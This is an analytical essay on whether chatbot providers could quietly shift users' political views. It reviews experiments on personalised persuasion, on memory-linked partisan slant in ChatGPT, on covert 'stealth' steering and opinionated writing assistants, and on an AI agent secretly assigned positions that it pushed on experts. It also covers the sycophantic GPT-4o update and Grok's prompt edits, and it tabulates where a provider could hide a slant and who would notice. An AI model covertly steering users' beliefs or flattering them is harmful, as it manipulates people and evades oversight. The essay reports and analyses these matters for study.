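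On a 0–100 scale of belief, people moved 10.4 points towards a harmful aim when the chatbot had their profile and 9.7 points when it didn't. They did not move reliably towards the benign aims in either case. This experiment was much less precise than the British ones. Each group had about 170 people, and their changes in belief varied so widely that having a profile could have reduced the chatbot's effect by 4 points or increased it by 5.

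Shen and colleagues also had four language models predict from each conversation how far the participant's belief would change. Adding the person's demographic details and personality scores clearly improved the predictions of only one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and made GPT-4o's slightly worse. A profile that helps so little in predicting how someone will respond can't be much use to a chatbot trying to persuade them.

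The secret experiment on r/ChangeMyView tested replies tailored to people who had invited arguments but had not signed up for a study. According to its extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, software inferred each person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. Replies written with this information changed the person's mind 18% of the time, compared with 17% for replies based only on the post and 3% for human users' replies. Only 478 posts remained after deletions, so the experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points between tailored and untailored replies.

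The University of Zurich's ethics committee had approved the experiment, and a researcher read every comment before posting it. But the researchers experimented on the forum's users without their knowledge or consent and inferred sensitive facts about them. The comments also included invented traumatic personal histories. The full study remains unpublished, so other researchers can check little more than the abstract.

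### Why other studies found more

Two often-cited studies seem to contradict these results. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had participants debate either GPT-4 or another person, and gave some of these opponents anonymised information about the participant. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports the results for 900 participants. The odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with this information than when it was a human without it. If 30 in 100 people would have moved towards the human's position, about 44 would have moved towards GPT-4's.

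Sandra Matz, who led the 2017 experiments with personality-matched Facebook advertisements, published the other study with colleagues in 2024. They had ChatGPT write messages to suit people's personality or political ideology. According to Akbulut and colleagues' summary, participants found the matched messages more persuasive than general ones and were willing to pay or donate more.

| Study | Information about the person | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
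|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Views, written reasons, up to nine other facts | Chatbots without it | Agreement, 0–100 | 0.43 points higher |
| Shen and colleagues | Background, values, personality | The same chatbot without it | Belief, 0–100 | 0.7 points higher for harmful aims, possibly chance |
| *Can AI Change Your View?* | Traits inferred from old posts | Replies to the post alone | Share who said they had changed their view | 18% against 17% |
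| Salvi and colleagues | Anonymised personal information | A human without it | Agreement after a debate | Odds 81% higher |
| Matz and colleagues, 2024 | Personality or ideology | General messages | Ratings of the message, willingness to pay or donate | Higher |

The findings on personalisation, which *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes as conflicting, conflict less when the studies' different comparisons are taken into account. The 81% figure combines GPT-4's advantage over a human with the advantage of having information about the person. *Successive Training Stages* treats it as evidence that personalisation is decisive, but the figure alone can't show that. The experiments that isolate personalisation compare an AI that has the information with one that doesn't.

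The studies also measure different outcomes. People may find a message that fits their personality well written and convincing without changing their opinion. Willingness to pay or donate is stronger evidence of persuasion, but it involves small sums of money, which people may give up more easily than a political belief.

The format probably matters too. What personalisation can add depends on how differently people respond to the same arguments:

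gain = average effect of each person's best argument − average effect of the best single argument

Suppose the rail campaign has two arguments, shorter journeys and cleaner air. For half the residents, the journeys argument shifts opinion by 8 points and the air argument by 4, and for the other half the effects are reversed. Using either argument alone shifts opinion by 6 points on average, while giving each half its better argument shifts everyone by 8, a gain of 2 points. If the two effects were 8 and 7, the gain would be only half a point, which is about what Hackenburg and colleagues found.

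A profile could help in choosing which of the two arguments to put in a short message, but a nine-minute conversation has time for both. Format can't be the whole explanation, though, because the political messages GPT-4 tailored in an earlier experiment were also short and did no better than the best general message.

Shen and colleagues suggest that a profile adds little because modern models already argue so well in general. If so, older models should have gained more from personalisation. But Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-Generated Ads* that Argyle and colleagues got only modest gains from it with GPT-3, a much weaker model.

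Some of the more alarming results come from experiments that an AI scored. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), language models try to persuade a client, and a judge model scores the conversation. Persuaders that could see the client's full profile scored significantly higher. The judge might be giving higher scores to replies that visibly use the profile, whether or not those replies would persuade a person.

The small gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found is the most reliable of these results, because it comes from a very large experiment that measured opinions before and after a real conversation. But the information about each participant came from a short survey, and a provider may have years of someone's conversations.

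### Answering what the person has just said

In the conversation experiments, even the chatbots without a profile could read what people typed. On Reddit, the general replies answered a post in which the author had explained an opinion. This may be why profiles added so little. If the resident writes that the rail line will go over budget, for example, a chatbot can respond to that concern without being given her age.

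To measure how much it helps for a chatbot to respond to what a person says, researchers would have to compare a normal conversation with one that was just as long and informative but ignored what the person said. None of these experiments did that. In the vaccine trial, however, a chatbot that knew each parent's main reason for hesitating did no better than the government's standard text.

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested a chatbot closer to the agents Rosenberg imagines, which watch a person's pupils while arguing with them. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that recorded their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In half the conversations, the researchers passed the readings to the chatbot and told it to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. They told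 participants about this only before the third conversation.

People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings and in 12 of 46 without them. The average difference was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, but with so few people the plausible range is 0.06 to 1.07. The readings also came with extra instructions, and the chatbot asked fewer questions when it had them. It may have been more persuasive because it sounded more assertive, even if the readings were no use to it. Giving it another person's heart rate would have been a good test of this.

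Adapting to a person can also make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues assigned some of 266 people to debate a controversial topic for at least ten minutes with a chatbot that started on the opposite side. People's opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position moved towards theirs. When the chatbot had personal information about them, both sides moved more. Either side was most likely to shift when the person told a story from their own life. A provider that wanted its chatbot to keep arguing for the rail line would have to counter this tendency to give way, which personal information could strengthen.

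### What memory does to political answers

Memory can give a chatbot much more information about a person than a survey profile does. According to Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*, ChatGPT gained a memory feature in early 2024, and Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot have since added one. One of Google's features can also draw on a person's email, photos and YouTube activity. Mint's *ChatGPT may know more about you than you can actually realise* describes a study of 2,050 memory entries that 80 ChatGPT users donated. ChatGPT had created about 96% of the entries without being asked, and 52% concerned psychological matters such as motivations, goals and states of mind.

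Knowing more about a user doesn't always make a chatbot's answers more accurate. Hindustan Times describes a man whose chatbot kept attributing his busy schedule and bad days at work to his divorce. A chatbot can also mistake a question about a child's health for one about the user's own.

Researchers at Princeton tested whether ChatGPT's memory changes its answers to political questions, and published preliminary results on the university's CITP Blog. In the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. A browser extension sent the same questions from each person's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Some questions asked where the candidates stood on an issue or what had happened at a local rally. Others named a priority, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for.

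The researchers needed the repetition to separate the effect of memory from the ordinary variation in how ChatGPT words its answers. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans). The researchers did not tell either model which answers had used memory.

With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations (SD) of the answers' slant, or less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Compared with the answer without memory, the answer with memory was at least one point closer to the user's party 19% of the time and at least one point further away 14% of the time. The shift was 0.11 SD for Democrats and 0.08 SD for Republicans, though the Republican shift could be due to chance.

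The shift also appeared in which candidate the answers named first, a measure that did not depend on the AI judges. With memory on, 48% of answers to Democratic users named the Republican candidate first, down from 56% with memory off. Memory did not change how positively ChatGPT described each candidate or whether the websites it cited leaned left or right, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise. Only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote endorsed a candidate.

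A slant of this kind flatters people's existing views and does not push everyone in the same direction. Suppose memory did the same to answers about the rail line, and supporters and opponents each made up half of the city. Supporters would get answers 0.10 SD more favourable to the line and opponents would get answers 0.10 SD less favourable, so the average would not move. If 60% of residents supported the line, the average answer would shift by:

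0.6 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.02 SD

The effect follows whatever majority already exists, so the provider cannot choose the outcome. It could still leave supporters and opponents further apart, because each group would read an account slightly closer to its existing view. The audit measured only the answers, so it is unknown whether such a small difference changes anyone's opinion. The audit may also have understated personalisation, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

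The researchers repeated the audit about a week after the election with 167 users. CITP Blog's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports a lean of 0.08 SD towards the user's own party, which could now be due to chance. ChatGPT was also more likely to name a candidate than before. When asked whom people should have voted for, given a priority such as childcare costs, it named a better match in 34 of 616 answers. Most of those answers favoured Democrats, and memory made no substantial difference to them.

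This second change went in the same direction for different users, so across many users it could matter more than the flattery. The new wording may have caused it, since the questions were now about a vote that was already over. The sources had also changed. Before the election, 78% of the answers to questions about how to vote cited Democracy Works, the official voting information service that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, and afterwards none did.

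The audits describe what ChatGPT does without any known instruction to favour a party. A provider with a political aim could use the same memories to choose the most convincing way to lead each user to the same conclusion. How much this would add to its persuasive power depends on whether memories are more useful for persuasion than the survey profiles were.

### Five days of advice

Memory might also make a chatbot more persuasive indirectly, by making people trust it. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, participants felt closer to their chatbot each day and found it more competent and useful, at about the same rate whether it had memory, questionnaire answers or neither. After five days, they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. However, these chatbots gave relationship advice and did not try to persuade anyone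 of a position.

After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice, by 0.35 SD for the chatbot with memory and 0.41 SD for the one with questionnaire answers. The chatbot with memory had nothing to remember yet, but it had the same instructions on how to personalise its replies, and Akbulut and colleagues think these instructions may explain the difference. The gap narrowed over the following days, especially for people whose chatbot had their questionnaire answers.

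Two results suggest that memory could still matter. People whose chatbot remembered them revealed more about themselves as the days went on. In a task on the last day, they also accepted slightly more of an AI's plausible suggestions (by 0.17 SD), but not more of its impossible ones. The researchers had not planned these analyses and did not correct for multiple comparisons, so either result could be due to chance. Akbulut and colleagues also describe a 2025 trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which access to past conversations made people more likely to see an AI as a friend than as a tool, but did not make the AI more appealing to use.

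If regular use builds trust by itself, the provider of a popular chatbot gains that trust without collecting much data. A rival campaign could buy detailed profiles of every resident and still lack that trust. As a reason to think that one provider would have a new power over belief, people's trust in the chatbot is therefore better supported than the idea that knowing their secrets makes its arguments more persuasive.

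### Learning which arguments work on one person

No published study appears to have tested whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive by learning, over months, which arguments work on a particular person. Most persuasion experiments last a few minutes. Even in the five-day trial, the chatbot's memory contained summaries of past conversations but no record of which arguments had worked.

Engineers have started to design such systems. *MERIT* (2026) describes one for persuading people about insurance. For each persona, the system records turn by turn how well logical arguments, emotional appeals and appeals to credibility have worked. It also estimates how persuadable the persona is and tracks the concessions in each negotiation. It uses the earliest 80% of a persona's conversations to build a library of advice that the language model can consult without retraining. The paper shows how a company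 might build such a system, but does not provide evidence that it would change a real customer's mind.

Learning about one person would be slow, because a single conversation says little about why her opinion changed. Researchers planning an experiment often use a rule of thumb to estimate how many trials they need to tell two methods apart:

trials of each method ≈ 16 × (spread of results ÷ difference between methods)²

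Suppose the results of similar conversations with the rail resident have a standard deviation of 10 points, and facts move her 5 points more than stories do. The chatbot would need about 64 conversations of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If facts moved her only 2 points more, it would need about 400 of each. A chatbot could act on weaker evidence than a researcher would accept, but it would rarely get feedback on her opinion after a conversation, and she would be unlikely to discuss the railway that often.

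A provider could learn faster by combining the records of millions of users and sorting people into types. But these types are also profiles, and they would help much more than the profiles used in the experiments only if they predicted people's responses better than age, party and personality do.

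## Whether quiet steering in everyday use changes views

In most experiments on chatbot persuasion, a researcher chooses the subject of the conversation. The provider of a popular chatbot could instead slant answers only when users raise a subject on which it wants to change their views. In one two-month field experiment, this approach changed people's views about a tenth as much as a single open argument did.

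### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the person's prior view without revealing that it was doing so. The second and third groups used an unmodified chatbot, and the third then had a single conversation openly meant to persuade them.

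| | Change in attitude, SD | Change on a yes-or-no policy question, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of quiet steering | 0.034 | 1 |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

Kalla preregistered the experiment, recording the plan in advance so that nobody could pick out a flattering result afterwards. The third group makes it possible to compare quiet steering with overt persuasion within one experiment.

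On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, quiet steering moved people by less than one point and the overt conversation moved them by 9, close to the average of 9.4 that Hackenburg and colleagues found in Britain. This suggests Kalla's participants were about as easy to persuade as other people in such experiments, so the small effect of quiet steering probably isn't due to an unusually stubborn sample.

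A rough calculation shows how precise the result can be. If the three groups were equally large, each had about 1,053 people, and the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between two groups) is

√(1/1,053 + 1/1,053) ≈ 0.044 SD

The plausible range extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly −0.05 to 0.12 SD. This range includes zero, so quiet steering may have had no effect. Even at the top of the range, its effect would be only a third of that of the overt conversation. Taking people's earlier views into account would narrow the range. On the yes-or-no question, the same calculation gives a range of about −3 to 5 percentage points.

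### Rare exposure or weak arguments

The 0.034 is an average over everyone who had the steering chatbot, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. It combines two quantities:

average effect = share of users who raise the subject × effect on those users

If every participant raised the policy, the hidden arguments shifted their views by a negligible 0.034 SD. If one in four did, the effect on those people was 0.14 SD. If only one in ten did, it was 0.34 SD, almost as large as the effect of an overt conversation.

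If quiet arguments are weak, a provider that slants its chatbot's answers will achieve little on any subject. If they are strong but people rarely encounter them, the provider would have much more influence over subjects that people constantly ask about, such as a rail line in the week before the vote. This is the distinction Chen and colleagues drew between receiving a message and accepting it.

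It seems a chatbot can persuade people even when it hides its aim. In an experiment by Shen and colleagues, secretly harmful advice moved beliefs by about 10 points. Every participant discussed the relevant subject, and the researchers measured beliefs right after a short conversation. But people may be more willing to take a chatbot's word on money or health than on a policy they already oppose.

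### How many open arguments would have the same effect

A provider could also invite its users to hear the case for the rail line. If a share s of them accepted and the rest were unaffected, the average effect would match that of quiet steering when

s × 0.36 = 0.034, so s ≈ 0.09

About 9% of users would have to accept, or about 5% (1 ÷ 21) based on the yes-or-no question. The figures differ partly because the 1 is rounded, and partly because a yes-or-no question measures only how many people switch sides.

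Far fewer people took part in the campaign texting that CBS News described, where about 1.2% of one firm's messages led to a conversation. At that rate, overt persuasion would move the average person by 0.012 × 0.36 = 0.004 SD, about an eighth of the effect of quiet steering. Quiet steering could therefore still be the better choice for a provider, despite being the weaker method, because it applies to everyone who raises the subject, whether or not they would agree to a debate.

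People might accept an invitation from an assistant they use every day more often than one texted by a stranger. If a tenth of users accepted, open persuasion would be slightly more effective than quiet steering. But this assumes that people who accept are as easy to persuade as those a researcher assigned to the conversation. Someone who volunteers to argue about a railway may already have firm opinions about it.

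The comparison also depends on when opinion is measured. If 40% of the overt effect remained after a month, as Hackenburg and colleagues found for one model, about 24% of users would have to accept the invitation to match the 0.034 SD effect of quiet steering. That assumes the quiet effect doesn't fade. Some of it probably would, although the effects of arguments from the early weeks of the experiment had already had time to fade before the end.

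### Writing with a slanted assistant

Quiet steering has worked better when people were writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a language model configured to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. Another 500 people then judged the opinions in the posts. The assistant affected what people wrote and also shifted the writers' own answers in a survey afterwards.

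In a larger study, published in *Science Advances* in 2026, about 2,500 people wrote about contested issues with an AI's help, according to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*. The researchers made the AI lean left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for convicts. In each case, the writers' attitudes "converged towards the platform's position". The AI's suggestions also influenced them more than similar suggestions in a fixed text.

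Writing with a chatbot may make a slant more effective because the writer has to accept each suggestion, rewrite it or think of an alternative. If she accepts it, the argument becomes part of a text under her own name. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a paper on how co-writing with AI changes the way people engage with ideas, says that suggestions can shape both the content and the direction of a text, and that earlier research had not explained in much detail how this happens as new ideas enter the writing.

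This suggests that the chatbot could change views on the rail line when it helps people write, not only when it answers political questions. A resident might ask it for help with a letter to the local newspaper. If its suggestions always emphasised journey times, she could come to favour the line more, and so could people who read her letter. But far fewer people write such letters than ask questions, so even a strong effect on each writer could be small across the city.

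### Slanted answers and accurate history

Short conversations with a slanted chatbot can also affect political choices. University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views* describes an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans made political decisions with help from either ordinary ChatGPT or a version with a liberal or conservative bias. Members of both parties who used a biased version were more likely to lean toward its bias than those who used the ordinary one. Petrova (2025), in *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*, reports that people who know more about AI may be less affected.

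Researchers deliberately built the slant into those chatbots. In a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus* with 1,912 participants, another team compared the summaries of history that AI writes by default with Wikipedia's. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that reading AI-written summaries could subtly shift social and political opinions, even when the facts were accurate and the question was neutral.

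This result fits the earlier example of an answer about rail that is entirely true but says little about the cost. But the comparison with Wikipedia doesn't show that Wikipedia is neutral. If two accurate accounts lead to different opinions, either or both may be slanted.

### When the chatbot does part of the work

The largest effect comes from an experiment on professional decisions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, according to the company's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026).

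The analysis included four decisions with more than one defensible answer. For each of these, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option. The specialists didn't know that the agent had been assigned an option to favour. On the four decisions, they chose its option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference therefore made them 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option (about 86% when the agent favoured it, versus 14% when it favoured the other).

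Its direct effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could be due to chance. But the earlier decisions affect what an analysis finds. The researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations from the agent's leans on those four decisions alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common one. They had not planned this calculation in advance.

More than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. The agent may have persuaded some of them, while others may have gone along with a reasonable suggestion so they could finish the task.

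A provider could use this kind of influence without changing any voter's opinion directly. Suppose the city's transport analyst uses an AI agent to forecast passenger numbers, and the agent recommends the assumption that favours the railway at each uncertain step. The council, newspapers and both campaigns would then argue over a biased forecast. The study had only 50 participants and one kind of task, so it can't show how often this would work, but it suggests that steering a few users in the right jobs could matter more than steering thousands of ordinary conversations.

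### Why the effects differ so much

| Study | How people encountered the slant | Subject | When researchers measured the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalla | Only when the policy came up | An economic policy on which they held the opposite view | Over eight weeks |
| Jakesch and colleagues | While writing about the subject | Social media's effect on society | In a survey after the writing |
| *Science Advances* study, as UNN reports it | While writing about the subject | Death penalty, genetically modified organisms, fracking, convicts' voting rights | Around the writing task |
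| Study of political decisions, as the University of Washington reports it | In a few messages while deciding | Political decisions | During the task |
| *PNAS Nexus* study, as Dolan reports it | By reading a summary | History | With the reading task |
| Herdagdelen and colleagues | While analysing data | Choices between defensible methods | During the task |

The clearest difference between the studies and everyday use is exposure. In all the studies except Kalla's, the task exposed every participant in the slanted groups to the slant. At home, a person may use a chatbot for eight weeks to fix spreadsheets and plan meals without ever encountering the slant.

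Familiarity with the subject could also matter. Someone who has already taken a side on an economic policy has reasons to resist being steered, whereas an analyst choosing between two defensible methods may have no preference. But familiarity can't explain all of the difference, because the writing assistant changed attitudes towards the death penalty, which most people have heard arguments about.

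The remaining difference is timing. Researchers who measure opinion during or soon after a task do so before the effect fades and before anyone else has replied. Suppose a hidden argument shifts a person's opinion by 0.36 SD, as much as an overt one, and 40% of that effect remains four weeks later, when opinion is measured. Fading would then explain a drop from 0.36 to 0.14 SD, but not the further drop to 0.034. That further drop could be explained if only about a quarter of Kalla's participants received one such argument, or if all of them received one that was about a quarter as strong.

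*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a conversation with a chatbot that had a persuasive goal shifted people's moral judgments for at least two weeks.

### Whether a warning would protect people

In the *Science Advances* study, the researchers told some participants beforehand that the AI would be biased, and told others afterwards that it had been. Neither message reduced the change in attitudes.

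Warnings have worked better in conversations that set out to persuade. In experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some people saw a general warning before a conversation of at least three exchanges in which a language model tried to change their views. In one experiment, another group also learned the model's specific motives. The paper concludes that such brief education gives some protection.

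Someone who has been warned of bias can question the next argument in a debate, but someone trying to finish an essay may accept a useful sentence even if she knows the assistant is biased. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies used different topics and warnings.

Distrust can also stop people from learning something true. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT, which tried to correct a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. A short message saying that the model was biased against their party made it less persuasive. A rail campaign could use the same tactic against an honest chatbot.

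A warning also requires someone to know about or suspect the slant, and few users seem to question political answers. Al Jadeed's *40 مليون رسالة.. ماذا يسأل الناس ChatGPT؟* describes a Rutgers University study of 3.9 million conversations by about 74,000 Americans. In conversations about politics, law and government, users objected to an answer 1.6% of the time and asked for evidence 0.22% of the time. The sample may not represent all American users, and people who doubt an answer may check it elsewhere without telling the chatbot.

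### One point among half an electorate

A one-point effect can matter in a close vote. In the earlier example, the rail line loses by 99,000 votes to 101,000, so 1,001 opponents would have to change sides for it to win. If half of the 200,000 voters use one chatbot and it moves 1% of those users from opposition to support, the vote is tied at 100,000 each.

That calculation is slightly too generous. Kalla's chatbot always argued against a person's existing view, so the 1 point applies to people who start on the other side. A chatbot promoting the rail line can't convert people who already support it. With users divided in the same way as everyone else:

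100,000 users × 50.5% opposed × 1% who change sides = 505 votes

The position the chatbot promotes would still lose, by 99,505 votes to 100,495. In an electorate of any size, the same steering would change the winning margin by about half a percentage point. Among 150 million voters, nearly 380,000 would change sides, but this would reverse only a very close result.

The estimate assumes that:

1. half of all voters use this chatbot, and they hold the same mix of views as other voters;
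2. the rail line comes up as often as the economic policy did in the experiment, and people respond in the same way;
3. the true effect is 1 percentage point;
4. everyone who changes an answer in a survey also changes their vote;
5. the effect lasts until polling day;
6. no other chatbot or campaign responds, and nobody exposes the slant.

The third assumption is shaky because the rough range for the effect ran from −3 to 5 points. At 5 points, 2,525 opponents would change sides and the line would win easily, while at zero no one would change sides. The fourth assumption is more reasonable for a ballot measure than for an election between candidates, where a voter may change her mind about one policy and still vote for the same party. If only one in five of the people who changed their minds also switched candidates, 101 votes would change instead of 505.

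Surveys have found that between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for information about elections, depending on the question, according to CITP Blog. Suppose the same shares of rail voters ask a chatbot about the line, and half of those who ask use the slanted one. It would talk to between 4,040 and 20,200 opponents. To convert 1,001 of them, it would have to persuade about 25% of the smaller group or 5% of the larger.

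One overt conversation changed the answers of 21 in 100 people in Kalla's experiment. If only 8% of voters ask the chatbot, the provider would fail even if its slanted answers worked as well as an overt conversation. If 40% ask, the answers would need about a quarter of that effect to succeed. These surveys cover elections in general, and a single local measure would probably attract fewer questions. But 65% of Americans say they at least sometimes see AI summaries in search results, where a slant could affect people who never open a chatbot.

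### Whether the small effect would hold elsewhere

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation. This is a convincing criticism of simple forecasts. Multiplying the effect of overt persuasion by the number of people with a chatbot would have overestimated the effect of quiet steering in this experiment about tenfold. The result also fits Tadepalli's account of recent elections, which showed no obvious effects, although a shift this small would be hard to see in election results.

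It is less certain that the result would hold for other subjects. The experiment covered one economic policy and tested arguments against views that people already held. A provider could focus on undecided people or subjects few people know about. In Epstein and Robertson's experiments, biased search rankings had large effects on people who knew almost nothing about the candidates.

Eight weeks is also short compared with the years people may use a chatbot, but a longer experiment might not find a much larger effect. If the steering is constant and people keep 40% of an effect after a month, eight weeks would already produce about four fifths of the maximum effect, which would be about 0.042 SD. If nothing faded, the effect would grow to about 0.22 SD in a year, or 5.5 points on a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25. The September 2026 follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that fading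 slows after the first weeks, so the effect after a year may lie between these two figures.

Participants could also still read the news and talk to friends. This makes the experiment realistic for a market with several chatbots and a free press, but it can't show what would happen if one provider steered most of a city's residents at once. Neighbours would then have read slanted answers too, and might repeat the arguments to each other. The effect on each person could therefore be larger than in an experiment where only scattered individuals had the slanted chatbot. It could also be smaller, because an opposing campaign that noticed public opinion moving would have a reason to respond.

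Kalla's chatbot discussed the policy only when it came up. A provider could instead have its chatbot raise the subject, for instance by mentioning the rail line whenever someone asks about house prices or a new car. That would increase exposure without forcing anyone into a debate, but each extra mention would also give users another chance to notice the steering.

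## What a provider can change, and who would notice

A provider that wants to steer users quietly has to change the chatbot, and someone might notice. The table compares five places where the provider could make the change. The entries for post-training and the system prompt are based mainly on documented cases, while the others are estimates based on how the systems work.

| Point of control | Time until users see the change | Users it reaches | Staff who must know | Trace outside the company |
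|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Months, with a new model | Everyone who uses that model | The few who select and filter text | Almost none |
| Post-training | Days, once the update is ready | Everyone who uses the updated model | Those who set the rewards; testers may not know the purpose | Different answers, perhaps release notes |
| System prompt | Hours | Everyone who uses that product | As few as one | The text itself, if the company publishes it |
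| Memory | Hours, if the provider edits the instructions for using it | People with memory on, each in a different way | A few | Only the answers in each person's account |
| Retrieved sources | Hours to days | Everyone whose question sets off a search | A few | The cited sites, but not the reason for choosing them |

### Training data

A provider that removed criticism of railways from its training data would have to train a new model before any user saw a difference. The employees who filter the data could remove the criticism under a general rule about quality, without telling colleagues the purpose. Everyone who publishes online also has some influence over the training data. According to Marketplace, a political consultant advises candidates to appear on Wikipedia, Reddit and Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages used to train chatbots. Changing the training data might suit a company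 that wanted to shift its model's general outlook lastingly, but it is too slow to influence a vote next month.

### Post-training and the flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company post-trains the models in ChatGPT. It first trains a model on examples of good responses. Then it has the model answer prompts, scores the answers with several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The weight on each signal affects which kind of answer wins. In a simplified version:

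score = quality + w × user approval

Suppose a model is trained on a reward equal to quality plus w times approval. A balanced answer about the rail line scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. The balanced answer gets the higher reward if w is below 0.5, and the flattering one does if w is above 0.5. Training can therefore teach the model to flatter without anyone instructing it to. A provider could favour the railway in the same way, by adding a reward for answers that make it look good.

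In April 2025 OpenAI accidentally made ChatGPT more flattering with an update to its GPT-4o model. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

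OpenAI began releasing the update on a Thursday and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update had passed OpenAI's checks. Automated tests generally looked good, and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company had no release test for flattery, and it did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. People noticed within days, partly because the flattery could appear in a conversation about anything, whereas a bias towards one side in a local vote would affect far fewer conversations.

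Deliberately changing a model's politics need not be expensive. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) cites studies in which relatively cheap extra training on politically skewed text moved a model to the left, the centre or the right. At a large company, evaluators and testers would still examine the finished model. But OpenAI says an update often combines many small adjustments, so a tester could approve the update without knowing the purpose of each adjustment.

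### The system prompt and Grok

Editing a system prompt is faster because the software adds this text to every conversation. The best-documented cases involve Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, which fits Musk's own views.

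Grok's behaviour drew public attention at least four times in 2025:

- In February it refused to use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, as reported by Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*.
- In May it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, when people asked about a baseball player or a picture of a dog. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) says a New York Times reporter documented this on the day it started.
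- In July it posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).
- In November it declared Musk smarter than Einstein and fitter than LeBron James, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*.

The company's explanations leave out some of what outsiders found or suspected:

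| Episode | What xAI or Musk said | What outsiders found or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| February | An employee added the instruction without asking anyone; Musk was not involved | Users found the instruction in the visible prompt. Grok's criticism of the two men stayed mild after xAI removed it, so other controls may exist |
| May | Someone made an unauthorised edit to the prompt | Musk had promoted the same theme, so critics suspected that Grok was following his agenda |
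| July | An update brought back old instructions and was live for 16 hours | One of the instructions xAI blamed was missing from its published prompts |
| November | Users had manipulated Grok with hostile prompts | xAI appeared to be deleting the posts |

The company's own statements show that one employee could change what Grok told everyone, despite a formal review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person who edited the prompt in May bypassed xAI's review. The company then promised stricter checks, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of its prompts. It is less certain that Musk ordered any of these four changes. They match his views, which suggests he may have, but an employee trying to please him could also have made them.

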